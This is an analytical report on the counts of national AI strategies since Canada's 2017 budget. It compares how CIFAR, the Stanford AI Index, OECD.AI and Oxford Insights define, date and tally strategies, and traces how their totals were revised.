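# How many countries have published a national AI strategy: the counts since 2017

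## What a national AI strategy is, and how the counting began

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out how a country intends to develop, use and steer artificial intelligence (AI). Most accounts treat Canada's as the first, because it announced funding for a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy in March 2017. Dozens of governments have since published their own. The best-known counts come from Stanford University's annual AI Index, OECD.AI (the online policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) and a yearly ranking by the consultancy Oxford Insights. Their totals differ. People often read a rising total as a sign that governments are paying more attention to AI.

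A national AI strategy usually contains a general aim, a list of priority sectors, plans for research and training, and some principles on ethics, and names a ministry or council to carry it out. Some governments add a budget. Canada's current strategy, "AI for All", is a large example. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) has six "pillars", which range from protecting citizens to forming alliances with other countries, and five priority sectors, including health, energy, transportation and agriculture. The government also commits to targets of 60% of businesses using AI by 2034, up from 12%, and a new supercomputer by 2031.

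*Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), an early count for the Canadian research institute CIFAR, defined an AI strategy as a set of coordinated government policies meant to maximise the benefits of AI and minimise its costs. A general digital plan that mentions AI does not qualify. Dutton left out Brazil's E-Digital Strategy and the Czech Republic's RIS3 Strategy because they cover AI without focusing on it, and Nigeria's announcement of a research agency for robotics and AI because it was a single initiative with no strategy around it. A strategy is also not a law or a regulation, so ministers who want binding rules still have to pass them. AI for All, for example, promises new privacy and online-safety legislation.

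### Canada in 2017, and who was first

Canada's strategy began as a funding decision in the budget tabled on 22 March 2017, in which the government proposed 125 million Canadian dollars (CAD) "to launch a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy for research and talent". Two days later, the insurance magazine Canadian Underwriter quoted the line in *Ottawa promises funding to address risk of food contaminated by listeria* (2017) and put the word "strategy" in quotation marks.

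The legal basis for Canada's strategy is a single sentence, section 115 of the Parliament of Canada's *Budget Implementation Act, 2017, No. 1* (2017), which received royal assent on 22 June. The section permits a payment of up to CAD 125 million to CIFAR in support of a pan-Canadian AI strategy but doesn't specify what the strategy should contain. The government had first introduced the same provision in a separate bill, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-43* (2017), and then copied it into the budget bill, as an opposition member pointed out in a hearing published on openparliament.ca.

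The Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a programme to bring together the research centres of Toronto–Waterloo, Montréal and Edmonton and to attract companies that want to invest in AI. CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a web page from 2018, lists four goals, starting with more researchers and graduates, and names three new institutes as partners: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Dutton placed Canada's strategy among those that deal almost exclusively with research and talent.

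Claims that Canada's national AI strategy was the first have become bolder over time. Dutton's 2018 summary called it the first "fully-funded" strategy of its kind. Two years later, Kung (2020), in *Building an AI World*, the second edition of the same CIFAR report, dropped the qualifier and called it the world's first national AI strategy. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) said Canada had "published" the world's first, although its link for the Canadian strategy leads to CIFAR's website. CIFAR is hardly neutral, since it runs the strategy.

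Japan's Strategic Council for AI Technology, 人工知能技術戦略会議 (2017), dated its strategy 31 March 2017, nine days after the Canadian budget. Other sources support that date. A draft in the papers for a committee meeting on 30 March, 人工知能技術戦略会議's *人工知能技術戦略（案）* (2017), still has blanks for the month and day, and the Cabinet Office of Japan also places the strategy in March 2017. If Canada's strategy is dated from royal assent in June instead of the budget, Japan's came first by almost three months.

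The Japanese document also looks much more like what people now mean by a strategy. The council chose three priority fields (productivity, health and care, and mobility), with information security as a concern in all three. It drew up an industrial roadmap in three phases, the first ending around 2020 and the second between 2025 and 2030. It chose three national centres to lead research, made plans for training, data and start-ups, and promised to review progress regularly. The document had no budget of its own, so Dutton listed it as a "guiding document".

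The United States was earlier than either. The National Science and Technology Council released *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) on 12 October 2016, according to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on information technology. That was more than five months before Canada's budget. The plan has seven priorities, including long-term research, ethics, safety, shared datasets and the research workforce.

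It is left out because the council set objectives only for federally funded AI research. Dutton still found no overarching American strategy in late 2018. Kung did count the United States, but from February 2019, when the president launched the American AI Initiative by executive order. NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) dates the order to 11 February.

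This reasoning would also seem to rule out Canada, whose strategy "for research and talent" is more or less confined to research too. The real difference is that Canada committed new money to a new programme, while the American plan set priorities for agencies that already spent about 1.1 billion US dollars a year on unclassified AI research.

On 28 February 2017, three weeks before Canada's budget, the South Korean policy institute SPRi was already presenting slides on the competition between national AI strategies. The slides list a Chinese three-year plan of May 2016, the American plan, and South Korea's own plan of December 2016 for an "intelligent information society". Some of these are borderline cases too. Canada can still defend the claim that it had the first funded national strategy, but whether it had the first national strategy of any kind depends on definitions chosen afterwards.

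Canada's Prime Minister presented the country's current strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026, promising legislation, investments and programmes over five years (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, 2026). CIFAR welcomed it as a renewal in its *Statement on Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026). Baxter, in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026), called it a high-level document with few timelines or details.

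### Four choices behind every count

The dispute over who was first is about what qualifies as a strategy and when it begins. Calculating a total requires settling both points for every country, as well as deciding which entities to include and when a strategy counts as published.

Whether a strategy counts as "national" can be unclear, as with Taiwan's. Kung included Taiwan among 27 countries and added the European Union, for a total of 28 jurisdictions. The AI Index's 2021 list also includes both. Counting only member states of the United Nations would exclude them and reduce Kung's total to 26. Neither list includes Hong Kong. Kung also excluded the strategies of provinces and regions such as Québec, Catalonia and Scotland.

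Colombia is the awkward case in deciding which documents count as a strategy. The AI Index defines a strategy as a policy document that aims to support AI's development and maximise its benefits for society. It excludes digital and innovation plans that do not focus mainly on AI, such as Brazil's digital plan and Japan's Integrated Innovation Strategy. Yet the 2021 list includes Colombia's 2019 National Policy for Digital Transformation and Artificial Intelligence. Kung omits Colombia, even from the countries still working on a strategy. Either decision is defensible, since the policy's title names both digital transformation and AI.

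Dates matter less for the cumulative count (strategies published up to a given day) than for the yearly count (strategies first published in a given year). Serbia's strategy covers 2020 to 2025. Kung dates its release to December 2019, but the AI Index lists it under 2020, so the two lists count it in different years. Often the choice of date makes no difference to the yearly count. The English translation of *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), by China's State Council, gives 8 July as the completion date and 20 July as the release date, both in the same year. The dates for Finland are further apart because the two lists use different documents. The AI Index uses a report from 2017, and Kung uses the final strategy of June 2019.

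Counts also depend on what "published" means. Cyprus put a draft strategy out for consultation, and its cabinet approved the draft in January 2020, but parliament had yet to vote. Kung therefore classed it as a strategy in development, meaning one that a government has announced or drafted but not issued in final form. A count that treated cabinet approval as publication would have included Cyprus that month. The AI Index still listed Cyprus as under public consultation in December 2020.

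Some discrepancies do not seem to result from any counting rule. According to Kung, Denmark released a strategy in March 2019 and set aside DKK 60 million (about 9 million US dollars) for it. The AI Index's 2021 list omits Denmark from both the published strategies and those in development. This looks like an oversight, which is easy to make because, as Dutton noted, a strategy may be a website, a white paper, a task-force report or a budget announcement.

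### CIFAR's counts of 2018 and 2020

Dutton's report, published in December 2018, lists 18 national AI strategies as of November, including Canada's. (The summary on CIFAR's website gives 18 countries following Canada, but the introduction gives 17, which fits the rest of the report.) Nine of the 18 had specific policies and full funding. The other nine were guiding documents that set objectives for later policy and had no funding when first announced. Each strategy counts once in the total, though funding ranged from less than 25 million US dollars for Australia's to nearly 2 billion for South Korea's.

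To compare the contents, Dutton sorted the measures in each strategy into eight policy areas:

- scientific research
- development of AI talent
- skills and the future of work
- industrialisation, meaning the uptake of AI by private companies
- ethical standards
- data and digital infrastructure
- AI in government
- inclusion and social well-being

Dutton then judged how much funding and attention each strategy gave each area, using only what the government had included when it first announced the strategy. Industrialisation was the top priority in 8 of the 18 strategies and scientific research in 7. Inclusion ranked last. Only five strategies touched on all eight areas, and seven touched on four or fewer.

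From this Dutton derived four types of strategy. Canada and South Korea had research and talent strategies. Australia, Denmark, Singapore and Taiwan had industrialisation strategies. The United Kingdom and France had comprehensive strategies, which spread money over nearly every area. The fourth type, the guiding document, was unlike the others because it was defined by a lack of funding rather than by subject. China's and India's guiding documents had goals in all eight areas and would have counted as comprehensive if they had been funded.

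Kung's second edition, published in May 2020, lists 28 published strategies as of January 2020 and another 18 in development. By then each of the world's 15 largest economies had a strategy or was working on one. Kung also replaced the ranking of priorities with a score from 0 to 5 for how specific each strategy's measures were in each area. Measures were most specific for industrial policy, talent, and data and infrastructure, and least specific for inclusion and AI in government.

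The count rose by ten, from 18 to 28, in a little over a year, although Kung reports that 16 jurisdictions published strategies after the first edition. The numbers differ because Kung applied new criteria and removed six of Dutton's original entries from the list of published strategies. Four of them, Denmark, Finland, Germany and the European Union, returned as new entries because they had since issued final strategies. Australia and Italy went back to "in development". The 28 therefore consist of 12 entries kept from the first edition, the four that returned and 12 jurisdictions new to the list, among them Russia, Qatar and the United States.

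The most notable demotion is Australia's. Its government had set aside AUD 29.9 million (about 22 million US dollars) for AI in the 2018–19 budget, and this appears to be the strategy that Dutton counted. Canada had done something similar in 2017, when it put money for AI in its budget, with a programme to follow. Canada's programme was bigger, had a name and had an institute in charge of it, which are fair grounds for treating the two differently. But Kung does not spell out the criteria for removing Australia and keeping Canada, and a reader with only the two totals would not know that any country had left the list.

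## The Stanford AI Index count, 2021 to 2026

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index once a year. Its list had 32 strategies as of December 2020, compared with 28 on Kung's list, which ended in January of that year. Later editions raised the total to 62 and then 75. Only three of the six editions from 2021 to 2026 give a total, and each new total comes with revised figures for earlier years.

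### Six editions and three totals

The AI Index's 2021 edition lists 32 published strategies and 22 in development as of December 2020. It labels the 32 as countries, although they include the European Union. Six of the 22 governments developing a strategy had a draft out for public consultation: Brazil, Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Poland and Uruguay. Some of the other 16 had a concept paper or an official announcement, and for others the only evidence was a news article.

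Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) tracks laws that mention AI in 25 countries but does not count national strategies. Canada's strategy appears in the policy chapter as legislation, because the examples include the 2017 budget act that allowed the payment to CIFAR.

The count returned in Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index Report* (2023), with 62 released strategies and 14 in development as of December 2022. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) raised the total to 75 as of January 2024. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) covers policy news, legislation and regulation, and public investment, but again has no section on strategies. The 2026 edition, released on 13 April according to AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026), maps strategies but gives no total.

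The three editions with totals also give a year for each strategy. The 2021 edition groups the names by year without adding them up, so the figures in its column come from counting the names.

| Year of release | 2021 edition | 2023 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2018 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 2019 | 13 | 26 | 24 |
| 2020 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| 2021 | – | 10 | 14 |
| 2022 | – | 2 | 6 |
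| 2023 | – | – | 8 |
| **Total** | **32** | **62** | **75** |
| **Total to the end of 2020** | **32** | **50** | **47** |

All three columns peak in 2019, so the peak year looks reliable. The number of strategies published that year is much less certain, because the count doubled to 26 between the 2021 and 2023 editions. Twelve of those 26 belong to countries that the 2021 edition did not list as having published a strategy. By the 2023 edition, Japan's and the United Arab Emirates' strategies had also moved from 2017 to 2019, and South Korea's had moved from 2019 to 2020.

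The AI Index changed the year it lists for Japan, which affects the argument over which country was first. The 2021 edition counts Japan's strategy of March 2017. The 2023 edition lists Japan under 2019, links to a strategy from 2022, and names Canada, China and Finland as the first countries to release a strategy. It doesn't explain why Japan, Canada's closest rival for first place, is no longer counted in 2017.

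### What the editions count as a strategy

In the 2021, 2023 and 2024 editions, the team listed government websites, OECD.AI and news coverage among its sources, so the AI Index total was never fully independent of the OECD's database. In 2021 the team described its list as an overview of "select" strategies. For the 2023 and 2024 editions it tried to check every country, and warned that it might have missed some. Part of the jump from 32 to 62 must therefore come from the wider search.

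The stated definition became looser. The 2023 edition repeated the 2021 definition and also described national strategies as government plans to steer AI within a country's borders. The 2024 edition dropped the definition and kept only a version of that description. Neither edition repeated the 2021 rule that excluded broad digital and innovation strategies.

The team may have dropped the rule or only the sentence stating it, but the later lists include documents that the rule would probably have excluded. Sierra Leone's entry links to a National Innovation and Digital Strategy. The Slovak Republic and Hong Kong first appear in the 2024 edition. The Slovak entry links to an action plan for digital transformation, and Hong Kong's links to ethical guidance from its privacy commissioner.

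The standard for counting a strategy as published also changed. In 2021 the team kept Cyprus and Poland off the published list while their drafts were under consultation. Both later editions count Bangladesh's strategy as published, based on a document with the word "Draft" in its file name. The 2024 edition counts Iraq among the countries that released strategies in 2023, but its link leads to a news report that the government intends to develop one.

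When the team couldn't find the strategy itself, it linked to a news article about the launch and marked the country with an asterisk. The 2023 edition has three such countries (Algeria, Botswana and Tunisia). The 2024 edition has 11, including five of the eight countries dated 2023 (Azerbaijan, Benin, the Dominican Republic, Iraq and Israel). The evidence is therefore weakest for the newest entries. This is partly unavoidable, because a government may announce a strategy well before anyone outside can find the text.

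### Three totals for the end of 2020

The AI Index has given three different counts of the countries that had published a strategy by the end of 2020: 32, 50 and 47.

The step from 32 to 50 works like this:

1. Start with the 32 strategies in the 2021 edition.
2. Remove the European Union and Taiwan, which the 2023 edition leaves out. That leaves 30.
3. Move the United Kingdom to 2021. That leaves 29.
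4. Add 21 countries that the 2023 edition dates to 2020 or earlier. That makes 50.

The United Kingdom moved because the team switched documents. In 2021 the team counted the AI Sector Deal, a 2018 agreement with industry, and in 2023 it counted the 2021 National AI Strategy.

The 21 additions are examples of backdating, in which a later edition adds a strategy to an earlier year and so changes the series' past values. Ten of these countries are not in any of the 2021 edition's lists: Algeria, Bangladesh, Botswana, Croatia, Denmark, Egypt, Greece, Mauritius, Romania and Sierra Leone. The 2023 edition adds Denmark, whose absence had looked like an oversight.

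The 2021 edition had listed the other 11 as still developing a strategy in December 2020: Argentina, Australia, Austria, Bulgaria, Chile, Cyprus, Kenya, Latvia, Poland, Switzerland and Uruguay. This is harder to explain, because the next edition dated their final strategies to that month or earlier, in some cases more than a year earlier.

Sometimes the earlier edition was probably wrong. The AI Index described Argentina's plan as not yet published, but the copy that the 2023 edition links to sits in a web folder dated September 2020, which suggests the text was already circulating. The 2023 edition is wrong about Australia, dating the country's strategy to 2018 but linking to an action plan from June 2021. It makes the same mistake with Austria, giving a date of 2019 but linking to a document from 2021.

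Both later editions date Cyprus's strategy to 2019. That date probably refers to a draft, which the cabinet had not yet approved.

The 2024 edition then reduced the figure from 50 to 47. It moved Australia and Austria to 2021, where their documents belong, dropped Botswana from the yearly table, and moved Kenya back to the strategies in development. Those four changes lowered the figure to 46, and adding the Slovak Republic under 2019 raised it to 47.

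Dropping Botswana and Kenya was reasonable on the evidence. Botswana's link leads to a UNESCO article about revising the country's science and innovation policy. Kenya's leads to a report on the website of Paradigm Initiative, a digital-rights organisation, rather than to a government document.

Of the three figures, 47 is the best to use because it corrects at least two wrong dates. It is still generous, since applying the 2021 edition's rules would remove Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Slovak Republic, leaving 44. A stricter check of all the documents could well remove more.

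### How much of each rise was new

Because of these revisions, the headline totals show faster growth than the dates in the 2023 edition do. By those dates, the count grew by 24% in 2021 and 2022, from 50 to 62. The headline totals nearly doubled, from 32 to 62, but 18 of the 30 added strategies came from revising the total for the end of 2020.

The rise of 13 from 62 to 75 splits in a similar way. Eight strategies in the 2024 edition have a date of 2023: Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Benin, the Dominican Republic, Ethiopia, Iraq, Israel and Rwanda. The remaining five are the net result of revising earlier years:

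| Change in the 2024 edition | Countries and territories | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Added under 2019 | Slovak Republic | +1 |
| Added under 2021 | Hong Kong, Malaysia | +2 |
| Added under 2022 | Belgium, Ghana, Iran, Jordan | +4 |
| Removed from 2019 | Botswana, Kenya | −2 |
| **Net revision** | | **+5** |
| New in 2023 | Eight countries | +8 |
| **Total rise** | | **+13** |

The yearly figures within a single edition are a better measure of how fast strategies are spreading than the change in total from one edition to the next. That change also reflects better searching, looser rules and corrections.

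The 2024 edition is also inconsistent. The text and the yearly table give 75 strategies, but the appendix lists 78 places that have one. The three extra places are Botswana, Kenya and South Korea. The appendix lists Kenya twice, once as having a strategy and once as developing one, with the same link both times.

South Korea is an extra name because it is missing from the yearly table, which lists "North Korea" under 2020, where the 2023 edition had South Korea. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the appendix links for both Koreas lead to the same South Korean government press release, which the 2021 edition had already used for South Korea and dated to 2019. The swap leaves the total at 75, but anyone who uses the table to study individual countries will get both Koreas wrong.

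### The low figure for 2022

The 2023 edition lists only two new strategies for 2022, Italy's and Thailand's, after 14 in 2020 and 10 in 2021. A year later, Stanford HAI raised the 2022 figure to six by adding Belgium, Ghana, Iran and Jordan. The earlier figure could easily have led readers to think that governments had almost stopped writing strategies.

The team already had evidence for two of the four countries. The 2023 edition lists Belgium's strategy as in development and links to an article on how the country "adopts a national plan" for AI. The 2024 edition links to the same article but counts the strategy as published in 2022. The 2023 edition also lists Jordan's strategy as in development, with a link to a government notice that the cabinet had approved it. That edition lists Ghana and Iran in neither category. The figure was low partly because the team recorded some strategies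 late, and partly because it read announcements cautiously, a practice it later dropped.

The most recent year in each edition seems prone to this problem. The figure for 2020 was 6 in the 2021 edition and 14 in the 2023 edition, and the figure for 2022 later rose from 2 to 6. The 2024 edition counted 8 strategies for 2023, its most recent year, and no later edition has published a table that would show whether that figure also needed revising. It may well be too low, even though Iraq perhaps shouldn't be among the 8.

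The slowdown remains even when strategies recorded late are included. According to the 2024 figures, 24 countries released a strategy in 2019, 14 in 2020, 14 in 2021, six in 2022 and eight in 2023. Each country counts only once, so the yearly figure was bound to fall eventually as fewer countries were left without a strategy.

The lists of strategies in development roughly indicate which countries will publish next. Of the 22 countries listed in December 2020, the 2023 edition counted 18 as having published, including the 11 with backdated strategies. Israel and New Zealand were still in development, and Malaysia and Sri Lanka were on neither list. Malaysia reappeared in 2024 with a strategy dated 2021. New Zealand is in development in all three editions, so being listed does not mean a strategy will follow soon.

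### The 2026 map

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) changed its method and built on data from Oxford Insights, the consultancy behind the yearly ranking of governments. Its world map groups countries by the year they adopted a strategy, with further categories for those developing one, those without one and those with no data. The section gives neither a total nor a list of countries.

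Counting the coloured countries on the map would be unreliable, because small ones such as Malta, Bahrain and Mauritius are hard to see. The dates are also unclear. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), the web page for the same chapter, describes a colour scale that runs from 2019, in dark navy, to 2025. It has no colour for 2017 or 2018, when Canada, China, France and several other countries released strategies, according to earlier editions. The 2019 colour may include earlier strategies, or the map may use the dates of newer documents, but the legend doesn't show which.

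Adding the new strategies mentioned in the 2026 edition to the earlier count of 75 would also be unreliable. The 2026 edition's examples of countries with new frameworks are Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica, but the 2024 edition had already counted Ghana under 2022 and Ethiopia under 2023. The 2026 edition also describes Mexico's strategy as "under development", although all three earlier counts list it as released in 2018 and the 2021 edition called it Latin America's first.

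The latest AI Index total that can be compared with other counts is still 75, for January 2024. Adding the five countries that are new and subtracting Mexico would give 79, but that number would mean very little because the seven countries are only examples and the two editions use different data.

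## Where strategies have spread: the OECD.AI and Oxford Insights counts

The AI Index team is outside government and searches for strategies itself. The OECD asks governments to report their own policies to OECD.AI, while Oxford Insights researches each country to rank it. Together, OECD.AI and Oxford Insights give a better view of where strategies have spread, but neither is complete, and trackers often disagree about when a country published its strategy.

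### What governments report to OECD.AI

The OECD has surveyed national AI policies since 2020. The *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2024) describes how, twice a year, the OECD invites a contact point in each participating government to fill in a structured survey. The contact point enters each "policy initiative", which can be any AI policy or programme, along with its description, budget, target groups and policy instruments. The answers go into the OECD.AI database, where a national strategy is one kind of initiative among many.

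The survey helps the OECD check how governments apply its 2019 Recommendation on AI, a set of ten principles. The OECD calls countries that have formally accepted the Recommendation "adherents". In December 2023 there were 46, the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine.

The report gives several figures for January 2024 that are easy to confuse:

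| What the OECD counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Policy initiatives of every kind, from 70 jurisdictions | 1,020 |
| National strategic and government-wide initiatives | over 50 |
| Adherents with a national AI strategy | 41 of 46 |
| Adherents developing a strategy | 3 |

Counting all 1,020 initiatives as strategies would overstate the total by a factor of about 20. The 70 jurisdictions are those that report to the database, whether or not they have a strategy. The figure of "over 50" comes closest to a world total, but it covers only participating governments and may include broad initiatives that other counters would not call strategies.

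The figure of 41 is the most precise. The OECD defines a national strategy here as a government-wide initiative to comprehensively steer the development and use of trustworthy AI. Nearly nine in ten adherents had one. Most adherents are rich countries, so that share is weak evidence about the rest of the world.

The AI Index's list for the same month has 75 strategies. It includes 43 of the 46 adherents, assuming its "North Korea" means South Korea, and lists the other three (Costa Rica, Iceland and New Zealand) as still developing a strategy. The two counts therefore differ by only two among adherents. Israel and Mexico might explain that gap, since later reports describe both as having no finished strategy at the time, but this is a guess.

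For countries outside the group of adherents, the AI Index lists 32 strategies and OECD.AI roughly ten. A few of the 32 are doubtful, such as Iraq's, but removing them would not close the gap, which exists mainly because most of these countries don't report to OECD.AI. If the adherents and the European Union make up 47 of the 70 jurisdictions that reported, only 23 others did. Those 23 supplied about 170 initiatives, an average of seven each, compared with 18 each for the adherents and the EU. Some of the 23 may have had fewer policies to report.

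Self-reporting therefore tends to miss countries with no formal tie to the OECD, many of them poorer, and these countries account for most of the recent growth in strategies. Its advantage is that an official in the responsible ministry should know about documents that a researcher abroad can't find or read, but the OECD depends on that official to answer. The OECD also reuses the answers in periodic stocktakes. One of these, *The state of implementation of the OECD AI Principles four years on*, drew on initiatives that governments had reported by May 2023, so it would have missed any policy reported later.

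The database has grown since. In April 2026 the *OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025), the page for browsing it, advertised policies from "more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations" and invited visitors to report anything missing. The new figure isn't directly comparable with the 70 jurisdictions of 2024 because it includes organisations, and it isn't a count of strategies.

### How Oxford Insights records a strategy

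Oxford Insights publishes a yearly index of how ready governments are to use AI in public services. In *Government AI Readiness Index 2023*, Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues (2023) scored countries on 39 indicators, from broadband quality to the number of AI start-ups worth over a billion dollars, and grouped the indicators into ten dimensions. One dimension, "vision", contains a single yes-or-no indicator, which is whether the country has a national AI strategy.

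Countries can score only 0, 50 or 100 on a few of the index's indicators. The strategy indicator is probably one of them, with 50 for a strategy in development, since Oxford Insights regularly separates countries at that stage from those with nothing.

The researchers find strategies through desk research, and the sources they name include OECD.AI and a policy portal run by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. The AI Index team uses OECD.AI too, and in 2026 it also used data from Oxford Insights. Because the three counts share some of their evidence, an error in one can spread to the others, and a country's appearance in all three is weaker confirmation than it looks.

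The number of countries in the index changes from year to year:

| Edition | Countries ranked |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 160 |
| 2023 | 193 |
| 2024 | 188 |
| 2025 | 195 |

Some of this is due to missing data. Oxford Insights leaves out any country with data for less than half of the indicators. In 2023 that removed Micronesia and Palau. According to UCLA's *Data Critique*, it removed seven in 2024, including North Korea, Monaco and Tuvalu. Adding the excluded countries back gives 195 in both years. Small or closed states like these are unlikely to add many strategies, but leaving them out changes the denominator, so comparing percentages across editions takes some care.

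The 2021 index offers a check on the AI Index. IT-Online, a South African news site, reported that 30% of the 160 ranked countries (about 48) had published a strategy and 9% (about 14) were drafting one. By the dates in its 2024 edition, the AI Index had 47 strategies at the end of 2020 and 61 at the end of 2021. A count of 48 at some point in 2021 fits those totals reasonably well, though the two indexes may not have counted the same countries.

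Oxford Insights changed its method substantially for the 2025 edition. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) asked how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, and used 69 indicators in six groups, or "pillars". Strategies now fall under the Policy Capacity pillar, which also covers the resources a government commits to its plans and its part in international cooperation. A high score therefore reflects more than the existence of a strategy, and a change in the score doesn't necessarily mean that the number of strategies has changed. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that four countries (Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom) scored a perfect 100 on this pillar. Egypt still ranked 51st overall.

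### Europe first, then other regions

The 2024 AI Index is still the best source for a regional tally, because Stanford HAI listed all 75 entries by name and year. The table below counts Russia and Turkey as European and keeps Azerbaijan separate.

| Region | 2017–2020 | 2021–2022 | 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 26 | 8 | 0 | 34 |
| Asia-Pacific | 7 | 6 | 0 | 13 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
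| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| North America | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Azerbaijan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **47** | **20** | **8** | **75** |

Europe accounts for more than half of the strategies up to 2020 and for none in 2023. All 27 EU members were already on the list by the end of 2022, along with Norway, Russia, Serbia, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, so few European countries were left to publish a first strategy.

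Three of the six strategies in sub-Saharan Africa date from 2023. Latin American countries published four in 2019 (Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay) but only three in the next four years.

Europe's total would fall slightly, to 33, under Oxford Insights' regional grouping, which puts Turkey and Azerbaijan in South and Central Asia. Even with those two countries included, Hankins and colleagues found that 78% of countries in South and Central Asia had no strategy in 2023. They also found that fewer than half of the countries had published one in each of three other regions: Latin America and the Caribbean, sub-Saharan Africa, and the Middle East and North Africa.

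The spread by income follows a similar pattern. Using the World Bank's income groups, Hankins and colleagues found that low-income and lower-middle-income countries accounted for half of the new strategies in 2023, including those announced but not yet published. High-income and upper-middle-income countries had dominated in earlier years. Fewer new strategies appeared in 2023, mainly because richer countries published fewer, so the poorer countries' share would have risen even if their own number had stayed the same.

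Hankins and colleagues name Rwanda as the first low-income country to publish a strategy. The first on the AI Index's list is Sierra Leone, under 2019, but that entry is based on a general innovation and digital strategy. Rwanda has the better claim if only strategies devoted to AI count.

UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, found that less than a third of developing countries had an AI strategy, according to eTrade for all's summary of UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*. Among the OECD's adherents, the share was about nine in ten a year earlier. The two figures use different definitions, and a few developing countries are also adherents, but these differences are far too small to explain the gap. Poorer countries now publish many of the new strategies, but they still make up most of the countries without one.

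### One country, several dates

It can be hard to say when a country joined the list, as Ethiopia shows. The AI Index's 2024 edition counts Ethiopia's strategy under 2023, but in December 2023 Hankins and colleagues described the country as still preparing to release one. A synopsis of the same index on ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, also describes Ethiopia as working on a draft.

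Ghana is similar. Stanford HAI dated its strategy to 2022, but Tashkent Times, in an article on Oxford Insights' 2024 index, names Ghana among the countries that formalised a strategy in 2024 after having one in development the year before. Other countries also have conflicting entries:

| Country | AI Index, 2024 edition | Oxford Insights |
|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | 2023 | intention only, December 2023 |
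| Egypt | 2019 | 2020 |
| Ethiopia | 2023 | not yet released, December 2023 |
| Ghana | 2022 | 2024 |
| Israel | 2023 | April 2025 |
| Senegal | in development, January 2024 | 2023 |

Business Monthly's *Governments Embrace AI* (2024) gives a third date for Egypt's strategy, July 2021, and gives November 2019 as the date the government founded its National Council for Artificial Intelligence. The AI Index's date of 2019 may refer to the council or to an early plan, not the finished strategy.

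Many of these conflicts probably arise because some counters accept a draft while others wait for the public launch, which may come a year or two later. Israel's case looks different. Iida and colleagues call its April 2025 plan the country's "first ever" strategy, so they evidently did not accept whatever the AI Index had counted two years earlier.

The conflicting dates mostly affect the yearly count. Using Oxford Insights' dates would remove Azerbaijan, Ethiopia and Israel from the AI Index's eight strategies for 2023 and add Senegal and Tajikistan, which Hankins and colleagues also list as publishing that year, for a total of seven. None of the seven is European, so the shift away from Europe holds with either set of dates.

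### New strategies from 2024 to 2026

The shift towards poorer countries continued in 2024. In its 2026 edition, Stanford HAI found that emerging economies adopted more than half of the new strategies in 2024. "Emerging economies" is a looser term than the World Bank's income groups, so this share can't be compared directly with the "half" for 2023. Tashkent Times gives five examples from Oxford Insights' 2024 index, all lower-middle-income countries: Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Uzbekistan and Zambia.

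For 2025, Iida and colleagues report first strategies from Israel, Jamaica and New Zealand, and new ones from Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Nigeria. Nigeria is listed as new in two successive editions, perhaps because its draft came out before the final text. Kenya's strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. Jamaica's is the third in the Caribbean, after those of the Dominican Republic and Cuba.

The AI Index's 2024 edition still listed New Zealand, under the year 2021, among the countries developing a strategy. Iida and colleagues say that New Zealand was the only OECD member without one until 2025. That would mean Mexico already had a strategy, which conflicts with the AI Index's 2026 edition.

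Taken together, the reports from Oxford Insights and Stanford HAI credit at least 13 countries with strategies that the AI Index did not include in its 75:

- **Africa:** Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal and Zambia
- **South and Central Asia:** Nepal, Sri Lanka, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan
- **Latin America and the Caribbean:** Costa Rica, Cuba and Jamaica
- **The Pacific:** New Zealand

Like the examples in the AI Index's 2026 edition, these 13 countries can't soundly be added to the 75. Senegal and Tajikistan, and possibly Cuba, belong to the period before 2024. But none of the 13 is in Europe, which confirms the direction of the spread.

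A cumulative count adds each country only once, so it misses much of the recent activity, in which governments are replacing strategies they already had. In 2025 Chile, Colombia, Peru and Uruguay updated theirs, according to Iida and colleagues, and Egypt released a second one. Ukraine launched a national strategy in November 2025, although the AI Index had listed the country under 2021. In East Asia, six countries with a strategy have issued a new version or an action plan. Canada, which also already had a strategy, released AI for All in June 2026.

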